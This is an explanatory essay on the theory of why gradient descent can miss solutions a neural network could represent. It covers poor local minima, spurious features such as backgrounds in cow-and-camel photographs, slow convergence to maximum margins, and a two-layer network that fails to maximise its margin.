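# Why gradient descent can miss good solutions when training data contain a misleading structure

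## What it means for training to miss a solution the network could represent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score that is positive for "cow" and negative for "camel". Training starts with small random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples.

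The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current weights w, so each step goes the opposite way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over every training example takes a lot of computation, so most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a random batch of examples. To make the mathematics easier, theorists often let η shrink to zero, so that the weights move along a smooth curve, dw/dt = −∇L(w), known as gradient flow. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats gradient flow as an idealisation of gradient descent with small steps.

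All of these methods are local. Each update depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so much better weights far away have no effect on it.

### Representable and reachable

A solution is representable if some setting of the network's weights computes it. It is reachable if training also arrives at such a setting from the usual starting weights within the time and data allowed.

Many theorems about neural networks concern only which functions a network can represent. For example, a few simple units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Stacking k copies of those units, each feeding the next, produces a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth, because each copy after the first doubles the number. A much shallower network can't reproduce all those teeth, even with exponentially many units. A compact deep network can therefore represent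 the sawtooth, but as Zhao points out, the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find that network.

Suppose the loss is a single bowl whose curvature lies everywhere between two positive numbers, α and B. Then each gradient step with η = 1/B cuts the squared distance to the best weights by at least the fraction α/B, so training converges to those weights from any starting point. A neural network's loss is generally not a bowl, and where training ends can depend on the starting weights, the step size and the noise in the batches. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that seemingly small changes to the setup can lead to fundamentally different classes of solution. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, distinguish "realizable" functions, which a network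 can represent, from "reachable" ones, which training can find. They argue that people who compare architectures by what they can express often forget this distinction.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The training data also affect which solutions gradient descent can reach. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and 950 of 1,000 training photographs show the animal on its typical background, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The other 50 show a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

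The animal's shape is the signal feature, the property of the input that determines the correct label. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which agrees with the label in most training examples but doesn't determine it. The 950 typical photographs form the majority group and the 50 atypical ones form the minority group. The minority share, λ, is the fraction of training examples in the minority group, here 0.05. The smaller λ is, the more accurately the shortcut predicts the training labels.

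A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these photographs right. But it gets every minority photograph wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

Accuracy measures only whether answers are right or wrong, while the margin also measures how far the network's output is from the boundary between the classes. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and f(x) is the network's output for photograph x. The margin is y·f(x), which is positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. A background classifier that outputs +3 for grass and −3 for sand has margin 3 on every majority photograph and −3 on every minority one.

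An example's margin also affects how much the example changes the weights during training. Under the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m, this influence is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.05 at margin 3. Once the network classifies a photograph correctly by a large margin, the photograph has little further influence, whatever feature the network used to classify it.

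### Four ways to miss

Suppose the network can represent a good solution, meaning that some setting of its weights makes it respond to the animal and ignore the background. Training can miss this solution in four ways.

1. Training stops at a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. The cow-and-camel network might get stuck at 80% accuracy because every route to better weights first goes uphill.
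2. Several solutions fit the data equally well, and training ends at a bad one. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand (λ = 0), a background classifier and a shape classifier would both have perfect training accuracy.
3. The good solution has lower loss, but the network learns a competing feature first, and that slows progress towards the good one. Once the background accounts for 95% of the photographs, those photographs pull only weakly on the weights, and the network may learn shape late or not at all; LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result of this kind for a small network.
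4. The gradient carries almost no information about the good solution. Pascanu and colleagues suggest recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, as an example: some functions that such a network can express may lie beyond regions where the gradient all but vanishes.

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. An example with two weights shows how this bias arises. Suppose a photograph has a background reading of 2 and a shape reading of 1, the model's output is 2w₁ + w₂, and the target is 5. The weights (2.5, 0) fit perfectly using only the background, and (0, 5) fit perfectly using only the shape. If gradient descent on the squared error starts from (0, 0), the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights can only move along the line through those two points. They stop at (2, 1),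 where four fifths of the output comes from the background.

The loss at (2, 1) is no lower than at the other two points. The starting weights and the update rule alone determine where training stops. A method that moves both weights by equal amounts at each step would stop at (5/3, 5/3) instead. Researchers mostly invoke *implicit bias* to explain why deep learning works so well, although the term can sound like a defect. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) describes the usual situation for large models, in which infinitely many weight settings fit the training data but differ in how well they do on new data. Gradient methods tend towards "simple" solutions among these, but what counts as simple depends on the optimizer, according to *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025).

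Simplicity bias is a related but narrower term for the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when a more complex one predicts better. For example, a patch of green is a simpler feature than the outline of a cow. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form, in which networks used only the simplest of several features even though each predicted the label perfectly.

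In practice, there is little difference between training that ends at the wrong one of two tied solutions and training that is too slow to reach the better one. At λ = 0, the shape and background classifiers tie on accuracy. At λ = 0.001, the shape classifier can achieve the lower loss, but a training run of ordinary length might still end with the background classifier.

"Good" also means different things in different studies. In work on local minima, a good solution is one with lower loss. Among solutions that all classify the training set correctly, it can be the one with the largest margin. For a sequence model, it can be the one that answers correctly on kinds of input that never appeared in training. A solution that meets one of these definitions may not meet another, so each case below has its own definition of the good solution.

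### Poor local minima

The oldest of these worries is about local minima. Pascanu and colleagues trace it back to Minsky and Papert's early critique of neural networks and follow it through the 1990s and early 2000s. Training then worked far better than the sceptics expected, and by the mid-2010s a popular hypothesis was that large networks have no bad local minima.

In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) looked for the smallest counterexamples they could construct. This was difficult because training kept escaping poor solutions. They eventually used gradient descent on the data, moving the points until the loss was flat at a chosen setting of the weights, and then checked that it curved upwards in every direction. One of the resulting datasets has ten points in the plane, five from each class, arranged roughly in a figure eight. On this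 dataset, a network with two hidden units and nine weights can get stuck at 40% accuracy, which is worse than giving the same answer every time, even though another setting of its weights gets 80%.

A smaller example, with a single hidden unit, can be checked by hand. The unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's graph is flat on one side of a hinge and sloped on the other. The data are five points: (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). With the hinge at 3 and the graph rising to the right, the network fits the first three points exactly and outputs zero on the last two, for a total squared error of 9 + 9 = 18. The last two points lie on the flat side, where a small adjustment can only raise or lower the whole graph. Their errors are equal and opposite, so a shift in either direction increases their combined squared error, and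 no small change reduces the total. But a graph that is sloped on the left and flat on the right can fit (−1, 3) exactly and output zero at the other four points, for an error of 14. To reach that solution, the sloped side has to switch from right to left, and the error rises on the way.

Świrszcz and colleagues show that any regression dataset gives a ReLU network at least one local minimum. If every unit in some layer outputs zero on every example, no gradient passes through that layer, and the network can do no better than output the average label. The network's width makes a large difference to how often training gets stuck. On a four-point dataset from the same paper, gradient descent succeeded in 16% of runs with two hidden ReLU units and in 86% with seven.

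Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured the effect of width much more closely. They trained a student network on labels produced by a fixed teacher network. Each network sums the outputs of a layer of ReLU units. A student as wide as its teacher can copy it perfectly, so it can always represent a solution with zero loss. The loss is an average over all possible inputs, so a failure to find that solution can't be due to a shortage of data.

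With 17 units in each network, only 13% of 10,000 random starts reached zero loss. One extra unit in the student raised that to 59%, and two extra units to 99.6%. (A separate comparison of optimizers in the same paper gives 77.5% for plain gradient descent with two extra units, so "almost always" may be too strong.) The problem grows quickly with the size of the teacher, as the share of runs that ended in a poor local minimum shows:

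| Units in teacher | Student of equal width | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 33% | 2% |
| 13 | 64% | 8% |
| 16 | 82% | 29% |
| 19 | 93% | 51% |

In a trapped student, one or more units are misaligned, pointing away from the teacher's units instead of along them. This alone would produce a large error and a strong gradient to correct it, but the correctly aligned units shift slightly to offset the error. The gradient then drops to zero, and the misaligned units stay where they are. Final losses therefore cluster at separate levels, one for each number of misaligned units. Adding a unit to the student creates a downhill direction out of some of these traps. With 17 teacher units, 28% of runs ended with exactly one misaligned unit when the student had the same number of units, and none did when it had one more. Traps with two or more misaligned units became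 rarer but still occurred.

This teacher's data aren't misleading, since the inputs are random and the labels are exact. The traps come from the shape of the loss, and a little spare width removes many of them. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) cites several proofs that, under certain assumptions, a network with enough spare weights has no bad local minima, though it also cites evidence that some practical problems do have them. So when a large network relies on the grass, a bad local minimum is probably not the first thing to suspect. Extra width can let training reach zero loss, but it also adds more weight settings with zero loss, and some of those classify cows by the grass.

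## A linear classifier that keeps weight on a misleading feature

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With the usual losses it has no bad local minima, so getting stuck in one can't explain why it relies on a misleading feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, used such classifiers to study how easy a task can be while gradient descent still learns to use a misleading feature. They made the task as easy as they could. A linear boundary on the signal feature predicts every label perfectly, while the misleading feature takes only two values and doesn't match the label on some training examples. The classifier can exactly represent the good solution, which puts no weight on the misleading feature.

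Training can still miss the good solution for two reasons. With a *statistical skew*, the majority group has more examples than the minority group, which pushes weight onto the misleading feature early in training. Gradient descent then takes an extremely long time to make that weight unimportant. With a *geometric skew*, the signal feature separates the minority group more easily than it separates the whole dataset. Even the classifier with the largest margin then uses the misleading feature, so longer training doesn't help.

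### Two weights, solved on paper

Reduce each cow or camel photograph to two numbers. The shape reading is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background reading is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier has a weight s on the shape and a weight g on the ground behind it. Its margin is s + g on every majority photograph and s − g on every minority one. The exponential loss, e^(−m) for margin m, behaves like the logistic loss at large margins and is easier to solve. Averaged over the photographs, it is

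L = (1−λ)e^(−(s+g)) + λe^(−(s−g))

Gradient flow then changes the weights at the rates

ds/dt = (1−λ)e^(−(s+g)) + λe^(−(s−g))

dg/dt = (1−λ)e^(−(s+g)) − λe^(−(s−g))

Adding the two lines shows that the majority margin M grows at the rate 2(1−λ)e^(−M), so e^M grows at the constant rate 2(1−λ). Subtracting them gives the same result for the minority margin, with λ in place of 1−λ. Starting from zero weights,

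majority margin = ln(1 + 2(1−λ)t)

minority margin = ln(1 + 2λt)

and g, which is half the difference, tends to ½·ln((1−λ)/λ).

Nagarajan and colleagues give this solution in an appendix. They leave the ½ out of the limit in their proof, but the bound they derive from it still holds. The numbers below come from putting λ = 0.01 into the formulas and aren't in the paper.

| Time t | Majority margin | Minority margin | Signal weight s | Spurious weight g | Share of g in s + g |
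|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 49% |
| 100 | 5.29 | 1.10 | 3.20 | 2.10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 9.89 | 5.30 | 7.60 | 2.30 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.50 | 9.90 | 12.20 | 2.30 | 16% |
| 10¹² | 28.31 | 23.72 | 26.02 | 2.30 | 8% |

The spurious weight climbs towards 2.30 during training and never falls. Its share shrinks only because the signal weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t. The share therefore falls roughly as 1/ln t and would reach 1% at about t = 3 × 10⁹⁹.

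Nagarajan and colleagues write that early updates add a spurious component that later updates take exponentially long to remove. In this example, later updates never remove it. The loss factors into e^(−s) times (1−λ)e^(−g) + λe^(g), and the second factor is 1 at g = 0 but 0.2 at g = 2.30. So for any signal weight, the loss with the shortcut is about a fifth of the loss without it.

The classifier still labels all four kinds of training photograph correctly, because the minority margin is positive from the start of training. But it can make errors when the shape signal is weaker. Suppose a bush hides half of a cow on sand, and the shape reading drops to 0.5. At t = 100 the output is 0.5 × 3.20 − 2.10 = −0.5, so the classifier labels the cow a camel. By t = 10,000 it labels the same photograph correctly.

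A larger spurious feature can make the classifier misclassify the minority group during training. Suppose the background feature is +B or −B. At the start, the weight s grows at rate 1 and the weight g at rate B(1−2λ), so the minority margin, s − Bg, changes at rate 1 − B²(1−2λ). If B²(1−2λ) exceeds 1, the margin immediately becomes negative. With λ = 0.01, this happens for any B above 1.01. With B = 2, the minority margin drops to about −1.3 near t = 4 and stays negative until about t = 43, when the majority margin is 4.6. A run that stops before then has a worst-group accuracy of zero. For small λ and a background feature at least twice the size of the signal, the minority margin takes roughly 1/(2λ) to become positive, so halving the size of the minority group about doubles the time needed to classify it correctly.

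### Why the later gradients are so weak

As with the logistic loss, an example's pull on the weights shrinks as its margin m grows, here in proportion to e^(−m). At the start, all photographs pull equally, and with λ = 0.01, 99 in every 100 push g upwards. By t = 100 (with B = 1 again), a majority photograph pulls with strength 1/199 and a minority photograph with strength 1/3, about 66 times as much. But there are 99 times as many majority photographs, so g still rises. The two groups balance only when each minority photograph pulls 99 times as hard as each majority one, at the limit g = ½·ln 99 ≈ 2.30.

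By then the pushes on g in both directions are very small. The net push falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.0016 at t = 100 and about 0.0000002 at t = 10,000. The gradient shrinks because the examples are becoming well fitted, an effect called saturation.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the 1/ln t rate holds beyond the two-weight case, for any of their easy tasks without a geometric skew. The spurious feature's contribution to the output, divided by the signal's, lies between two bounds proportional to 1/ln t. Both bounds are zero when the groups are of equal size (λ = 0.5) and grow as the minority share shrinks. They also ran SGD with the logistic loss on 2,048 examples of the four-point task. Even after long training, the spurious feature's share had stagnated at a level that depended on λ.

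### Slow rotation towards the largest margin

Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any answer, so margins should be compared between weight vectors of the same length, or norm. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose smallest margin is largest at a given norm. In the two-weight example it has g = 0, because any weight on the background lowers the minority margin. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. According to Zhao, late training increases the norm while slowly rotating the direction. For nonlinear networks, training can settle on a solution whose margin is smaller than the maximum.

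The rotation is as slow as the table suggests. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of ways to remove shortcuts, gives the rate as 1/log t. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction. The cosine's shortfall from 1, which is perfect alignment, shrinks as 1/log² t. The two rates agree because the shortfall is proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small.

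Bao shows that early training achieves a useful amount of alignment, but not all of it. If the data are scaled so that no input is longer than 1, and γ is the largest achievable margin, the proof guarantees that the cosine reaches about γ during an early phase, or √γ on favourable datasets. For γ = 0.1, √γ is about 0.32. During this phase the alignment improves in proportion to ln ln t, and Bao proves that with small steps it can't improve faster. In simulations, the early alignment exceeded the guarantee.

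The guarantee is weak for the shortcut problem, though. In the two-weight example, γ is 0.71 and two equal weights give a cosine of 0.71, so a classifier can meet the guarantee with as much weight on the background as on the animal.

Larger steps may help. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that with a step size of 1/ε, gradient descent reduces the loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). But this result concerns the loss, and a classifier with a low loss can still put considerable weight on the shortcut. In the two-weight example under gradient flow, the loss is about 0.000001 at t = 1,000,000, but the background still accounts for 16% of the weight.

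### When the largest margin itself uses the shortcut

So far the maximum-margin classifier has been the good solution, and the only problem was reaching it, but a small change to the data makes it a bad one. The background readings are still ±1 and the majority animals have shape readings of ±1, but the few minority animals are now very clear, with shape readings of ±3. Finding the maximum margin is the same as finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the shape needs s = 1, so its weight vector has length 1. The weights s = 0.5 and g = 0.5 also give every example a margin of exactly 1 (0.5 + 0.5 for the majority, 1.5 − 0.5 for the minority), and their length is only 0.71, the shortest possible. With these weights, the shape and background of an ordinary cow on sand cancel out, so the classifier outputs zero on a new photograph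 of one.

These figures are only an illustration, but Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They split handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and turned each image into 50,000 random features. As they included more images, the shortest weight vector that separated the classes with a margin of 1 grew longer. They suspect, but have not proved, that this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases. A small minority group would then contain few hard cases, and a small weight on the signal feature could separate it.

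Let R be the length of the weights needed to separate the minority group by signal alone, divided by the length needed for the whole dataset. For a spurious feature of size 1, their theorem in its simplified form bounds the spurious weight of the maximum-margin classifier:

1 − 2√R ≤ g ≤ 1/R − 1

If R = 1, g can't be positive. If R = 0.01, g is at least 0.8, so swapping a photograph's background lowers its margin by at least 1.6. A photograph with a margin of 1 would end up at −0.6 or below.

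Their clearest numbers come from a dataset about obesity, with features such as height, weight and habits. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the original data made no errors on the test set. They then built a biased training set in which using public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10, or 1.7%. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where transport agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it didn't, even though its weight on transport was only 0.12 of the length of the weight vector. In the two-weight example, the same ratio is 0.55 at t = 100, yet the classifier makes no errors, so the size of the spurious weight doesn't reliably indicate how many errors it causes.

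The shortcut can also be hard to spot. In another experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images that were tinted blue, except for about 20 tinted green. The tint was unrelated to the label, yet accuracy fell by 20 points or more when every test image was green. They attribute this to the difference between the two colour channels, which contains an image of the animal, and the sign of that image flips with the tint. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

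A real dataset usually has both skews at once, so Nagarajan and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with each value of the spurious feature, for a balanced set of 60,000. Then they duplicated images in the majority group until it was ten times the size of the minority group. Duplicates don't move any data points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. But a network trained on the unbalanced set was less robust to changes in the spurious feature than one trained on the balanced set, and a similar experiment with small colour photographs gave the same result. In the photograph experiment, even the network trained on the balanced set wasn't fully robust, which they suspect is related to how neural networks learn features. The two skews probably don't explain everything outside linear models.

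### Memorising the exceptions

The largest-margin classifier uses the shortcut if it can memorise the minority examples, even when the signal feature doesn't make them easy to classify. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Cross-entropy with two classes is the logistic loss. Each of their inputs has 300 numbers: a signal feature of size 1 that always matches the label, a spurious feature of size 10 that matches it 90% of the time, and 298 numbers of noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

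After 50,000 passes through the data, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was below 40%. On new examples, the classifier correctly classified about 90% of the majority group and about 30% of the minority group. It used the shortcut for the majority and fitted the minority training examples using their noise, which doesn't help classify new examples.

The reason is again the length of the weight vector. Because the spurious feature is ten times as large as the signal, it needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same amount to the margin. Relying on it misclassifies the minority examples, but weights on the noise can correct this. Each minority example has its own noise pattern, so weights that match those patterns raise the minority margins in proportion to the number of noise dimensions, d, and disturb the majority margins only in proportion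 to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that if the minority group is small enough, and d and the size of the spurious feature are large enough, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the signal and is at most 50% accurate on new minority examples. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples, as in their experiment.

They also criticise the earlier theory, arguing that a positive weight on the spurious feature doesn't by itself imply poor accuracy. The two-weight example supports their argument.

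Puli and colleagues change the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes some threshold, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In the two-weight example, equal margins mean s + g = s − g, so g must be zero. They tested four losses of this kind. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary training and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the four losses. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it was 72.8% with ordinary training and between 79.4% and 82.8% with the four losses. These are averages of only two runs each, and the ordinary CelebA result varied a lot, but all four losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets they tried.

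Nagarajan and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for a statistical skew, which is to show the minority examples more often. This removes the skew, since the limit of g is exactly zero at λ = 0.5. But as Puli and colleagues point out, reweighting examples doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, so it can't remove a geometric skew in the long run. For a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues propose scaling down the minority margins during training, which requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

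They also recommend weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because it speeds up convergence to the maximum margin. The penalty has to be weak. With a penalty of 0.0005(s² + g²), training in the two-weight example settles at about s = 4.0 and g = 1.8. The classifier then relies more on the background than it does at t = 10,000 without a penalty.

### Saturation at a wrong label

Saturation can also keep a network from correcting a mistake when the misleading structure is in the labels. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, studied a standard correction for mislabelled data. The correction converts the network's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the label an annotator would record, then compares those with the recorded label. This requires knowing how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. With unlimited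 data, the corrected loss has its minimum at the true class probabilities.

Many researchers blamed the method's disappointing results on poor estimates of those error rates, so Feng and colleagues gave it the exact rates. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, test accuracy rose early in training and then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

Part of the explanation is that the guarantee holds for the average over unlimited data, but a large network can fit each image separately. For a single image, the corrected loss is lowest when the network assigns probability 1 to the class most likely to have produced the recorded label. If mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, that class is the recorded one. In that case, a network that memorises a wrong label has minimised its training loss.

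Training can stall in this way only if the labelling mistakes are uneven. In an example from the paper, annotators label 45% of birds as dogs but only 40% of dogs as dogs. For a bird labelled "dog", the corrected loss is therefore lowest at "bird", the true class. If the network is undecided between the two, the paper's gradient formula gives a push towards "bird" of strength 0.029. If the network has already learned the recorded label and gives "dog" a probability of 0.999, the push is about 0.0001, more than 200 times weaker. Feng and colleagues argue that networks fit the recorded labels early and then can't escape, because the gradient is almost zero wherever the network is nearly certain, even where it is wrong. They derive this from the gradient on a single example. Their argument is plausible for uneven noise, but if the mistakes are evenly spread, the collapse in their accuracy curves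 can be explained without it.

Making memorisation harder helped in some cases. Feng and colleagues froze a network that had already learned general image features, trained only a linear classifier on top of it, and blended pairs of training images. On CIFAR-10 with 90% label noise, accuracy was 82.5%, against 42.9% for the standard correction. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, the same method reached only 61.9%, against 69.8% for the standard correction. Training the whole network instead raised accuracy to 72.2%.

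## Three added data points that stop a small network from maximising its margin

Gradient descent on a linear classifier eventually turns the weights towards the largest margin, but networks with a hidden layer have no such general guarantee. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved that a small network does reach the largest margin on one family of datasets. They also proved that adding three suitable points to any dataset that a straight boundary can separate makes the network end with a smaller margin than it could achieve.

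Their network has m hidden units, or neurons:

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x)

Here φ is a Leaky ReLU, which outputs z for a positive input z and αz for a negative one, with α between 0 and 1. Gradient flow on the logistic loss trains both the input weights w and the output weights a from small random values. The normalised margin is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the squared length of the full weight vector. The length is squared because doubling every weight quadruples the output. The good solution in this section is the one with the largest normalised margin.

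Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow on such a network turns the weights towards a stationary point of the margin, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in a nonlinear network such a point isn't necessarily the global optimum. Lyu and colleagues give an example with six data points: (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the positive class and their mirror images through the origin in the negative class. A network of three ordinary ReLU neurons with a bent boundary is a stationary point of the margin for this data. Its normalised margin is 0.21, while a network with a straight boundary has 0.25. One has to follow training from the start to find out which of the two it reaches.

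### When training does reach the largest margin

The positive theorem covers datasets that are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every point x in one class, −x is in the other. On such data, the network with the largest margin always computes a linear function. This is because any neuron can be split into two opposite ones, (a, w) and (−a, −w), without lowering the margin, and their bends cancel, since φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z.

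Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches this solution if the starting weights are small enough. For a network with m neurons, where m is at least two, this holds with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)). The exception is when all the neurons initially move in the same direction, which happens in about one in 500 runs with ten neurons.

They also tried data without exact symmetry, drawing between 10 and 100 random points in 50 dimensions and labelling them with a linear rule. At every sample size, the trained network's test error was close to that of the maximum-margin linear classifier (30.5% against 30.2% with 10 points, and 2.9% for both with 100). So the theorem's conclusion isn't limited to perfectly symmetric data.

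### The three points

Let w\* be the unit vector perpendicular to the original data's maximum-margin boundary, pointing to the positive side, and let w⊥ be a unit vector along the boundary. The added points all have the label +1:

- x₁ = H·w\*
- x₂ = ε·w\* + K·w⊥
- x₃ = ε·w\* − K·w⊥

H and K are large and ε is small. In two dimensions, the boundary can be drawn as a vertical line through the origin with the positive class on the right. The first point lies far to the right. The other two lie just to the right of the line, one far above the origin and one far below it. Lyu and colleagues call all three points "hints" because they are consistent with the original boundary.

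Theorem 6.2 states that for suitable H, K and ε, and small enough starting weights, gradient flow converges in direction to ½φ(w\*·x). This function is a single Leaky ReLU with a straight boundary, however many neurons the network has. The result holds with probability 1 − 2^(−m), because the proof requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight. The proof also assumes that gradient flow follows a unique path from certain starting points, which isn't guaranteed because the loss has kinks.

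For a small example, let the original data be (1, 0) in the positive class and (−1, 0) in the negative class, with α = 0.5, H = 40, K = 1 and ε = 0.1. These values satisfy the proof's conditions, but the example and its figures aren't from the paper. The table compares the solution that training reaches with a better one, which has two equal neurons, one pointing 45° above the horizontal and the other 45° below. Both weight vectors have length 1.

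| Training point | Margin, solution reached | Margin, two-direction network |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 0) | 20 | 14.1 |
| (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | 0.05 | 0.115 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.177 |

The smallest margin is more than twice as large in the two-direction network. Its boundary bends to the left above and below the origin, so the two hints near the boundary are 0.41 away from it instead of 0.1. The network can represent this solution with two or more neurons.

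### Why training ends at the smaller margin

While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero on every example, so all examples pull equally hard. The loss is then approximately ln 2 − Σ aₖG(wₖ), where

G(w) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢφ(w·xᵢ)

and n is the number of training points. Each neuron therefore moves almost as if the others weren't there. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards a direction in which G is high, and one with a negative output weight turns towards a direction in which G is low. This phase is known as early alignment, because the neurons change direction a great deal before they are large enough to affect the output.

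The far point changes the shape of G. Without it, G in the example has three peaks, one along the horizontal and one about 17° to either side. Positive neurons would settle on different peaks depending on where they started, and a network whose neurons point in several directions can bend its boundary. With H = 40, only the horizontal peak remains, so every positive neuron turns towards it.

The negative neurons point left and grow more slowly than the positive ones, which point right. A right-pointing neuron passes the far point at full strength, but a left-pointing neuron multiplies it by α. In the example, a negative neuron has grown only about 390-fold by the time a positive one has grown 100,000-fold. Smaller starting weights leave more time for this gap to widen, and as those weights approach zero, the negative neurons' contribution vanishes. On symmetric data, the two groups grow at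 the same rate and both contribute to the trained network.

The surviving neurons now point the same way, so they switch slope at the same inputs and receive gradients in proportion to their size. They therefore keep pointing the same way and act as a single neuron with a straight boundary. Training turns this neuron towards the direction that gives the largest margin a single neuron can have. The two hints near the boundary fix this direction, since tilting the neuron upwards brings the lower hint closer to the boundary and tilting it downwards brings the upper one closer.

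Later training could still separate the neurons if a small separation improved the margin, but it doesn't. Suppose half of them tilt up and half tilt down by the same angle. Up to 5.7°, both hints remain on the positive side of every neuron, so the boundary stays straight and the margin falls slightly, by 0.5% in all. Only past about 6° does the bend raise the margin above its old value. Lyu and colleagues prove the general version. The one-neuron solution is a local maximum of the margin among networks whose output weights keep their original signs, and gradient flow that comes close enough to it, with large enough weights, keeps that margin. (The starting weights in this theorem are balanced so that |aₖ| equals the length of wₖ, which guarantees that the signs never change.)

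### Size and position, not number

Three points are enough only because the first can be arbitrarily far away. φ scales with its input, so one point at (40, 0) contributes as much to G as 40 points at (1, 0). In the example, the proof requires H above 37.8, although the side peaks of G already disappear at about H = 3.4.

The required H grows with the dataset. With 1,000 original points, each at distance 1 from the boundary and 1 from the axis along w\*, and the other values unchanged, the proof's formula gives an H of about 19,000. The three added points make up only about 0.3% of this dataset, but one of them is more than 10,000 times as far from the origin as an original point.

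The minority share λ doesn't measure this kind of disruption. It is zero here because a straight boundary classifies every training point correctly, so there is no minority group. The scale of the inputs matters more. Rescaling every input in the small example to length 1 restores the side peaks of G, but this alone doesn't guarantee that training finds the largest margin.

Lyu and colleagues also describe a dataset that doesn't need an outlier. The positive class lies in two horizontal bands, and the negative class lies in a band between them, on the other side of a narrow vertical gap. A larger number of positive points can have the same effect here as the far point. They trained networks on this dataset and on a hinted one, using gradient descent from starting weights 0.001 times the usual size, and both ended with straight boundaries.

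### A smaller margin is not a higher test error

The network in Theorem 6.2 classifies every training point correctly, and its loss tends to zero. It reaches the maximum-margin boundary of the original data, so it classifies new inputs the same way as a maximum-margin linear classifier trained without the three points. If the true rule is linear, this may well be the best outcome.

Margin matters because it appears in upper bounds on test error that shrink as the margin grows. The theorem refutes the hoped-for guarantee that gradient descent on a two-layer network always maximises the margin. It does not show that test accuracy falls, because an upper bound can change without the error changing.

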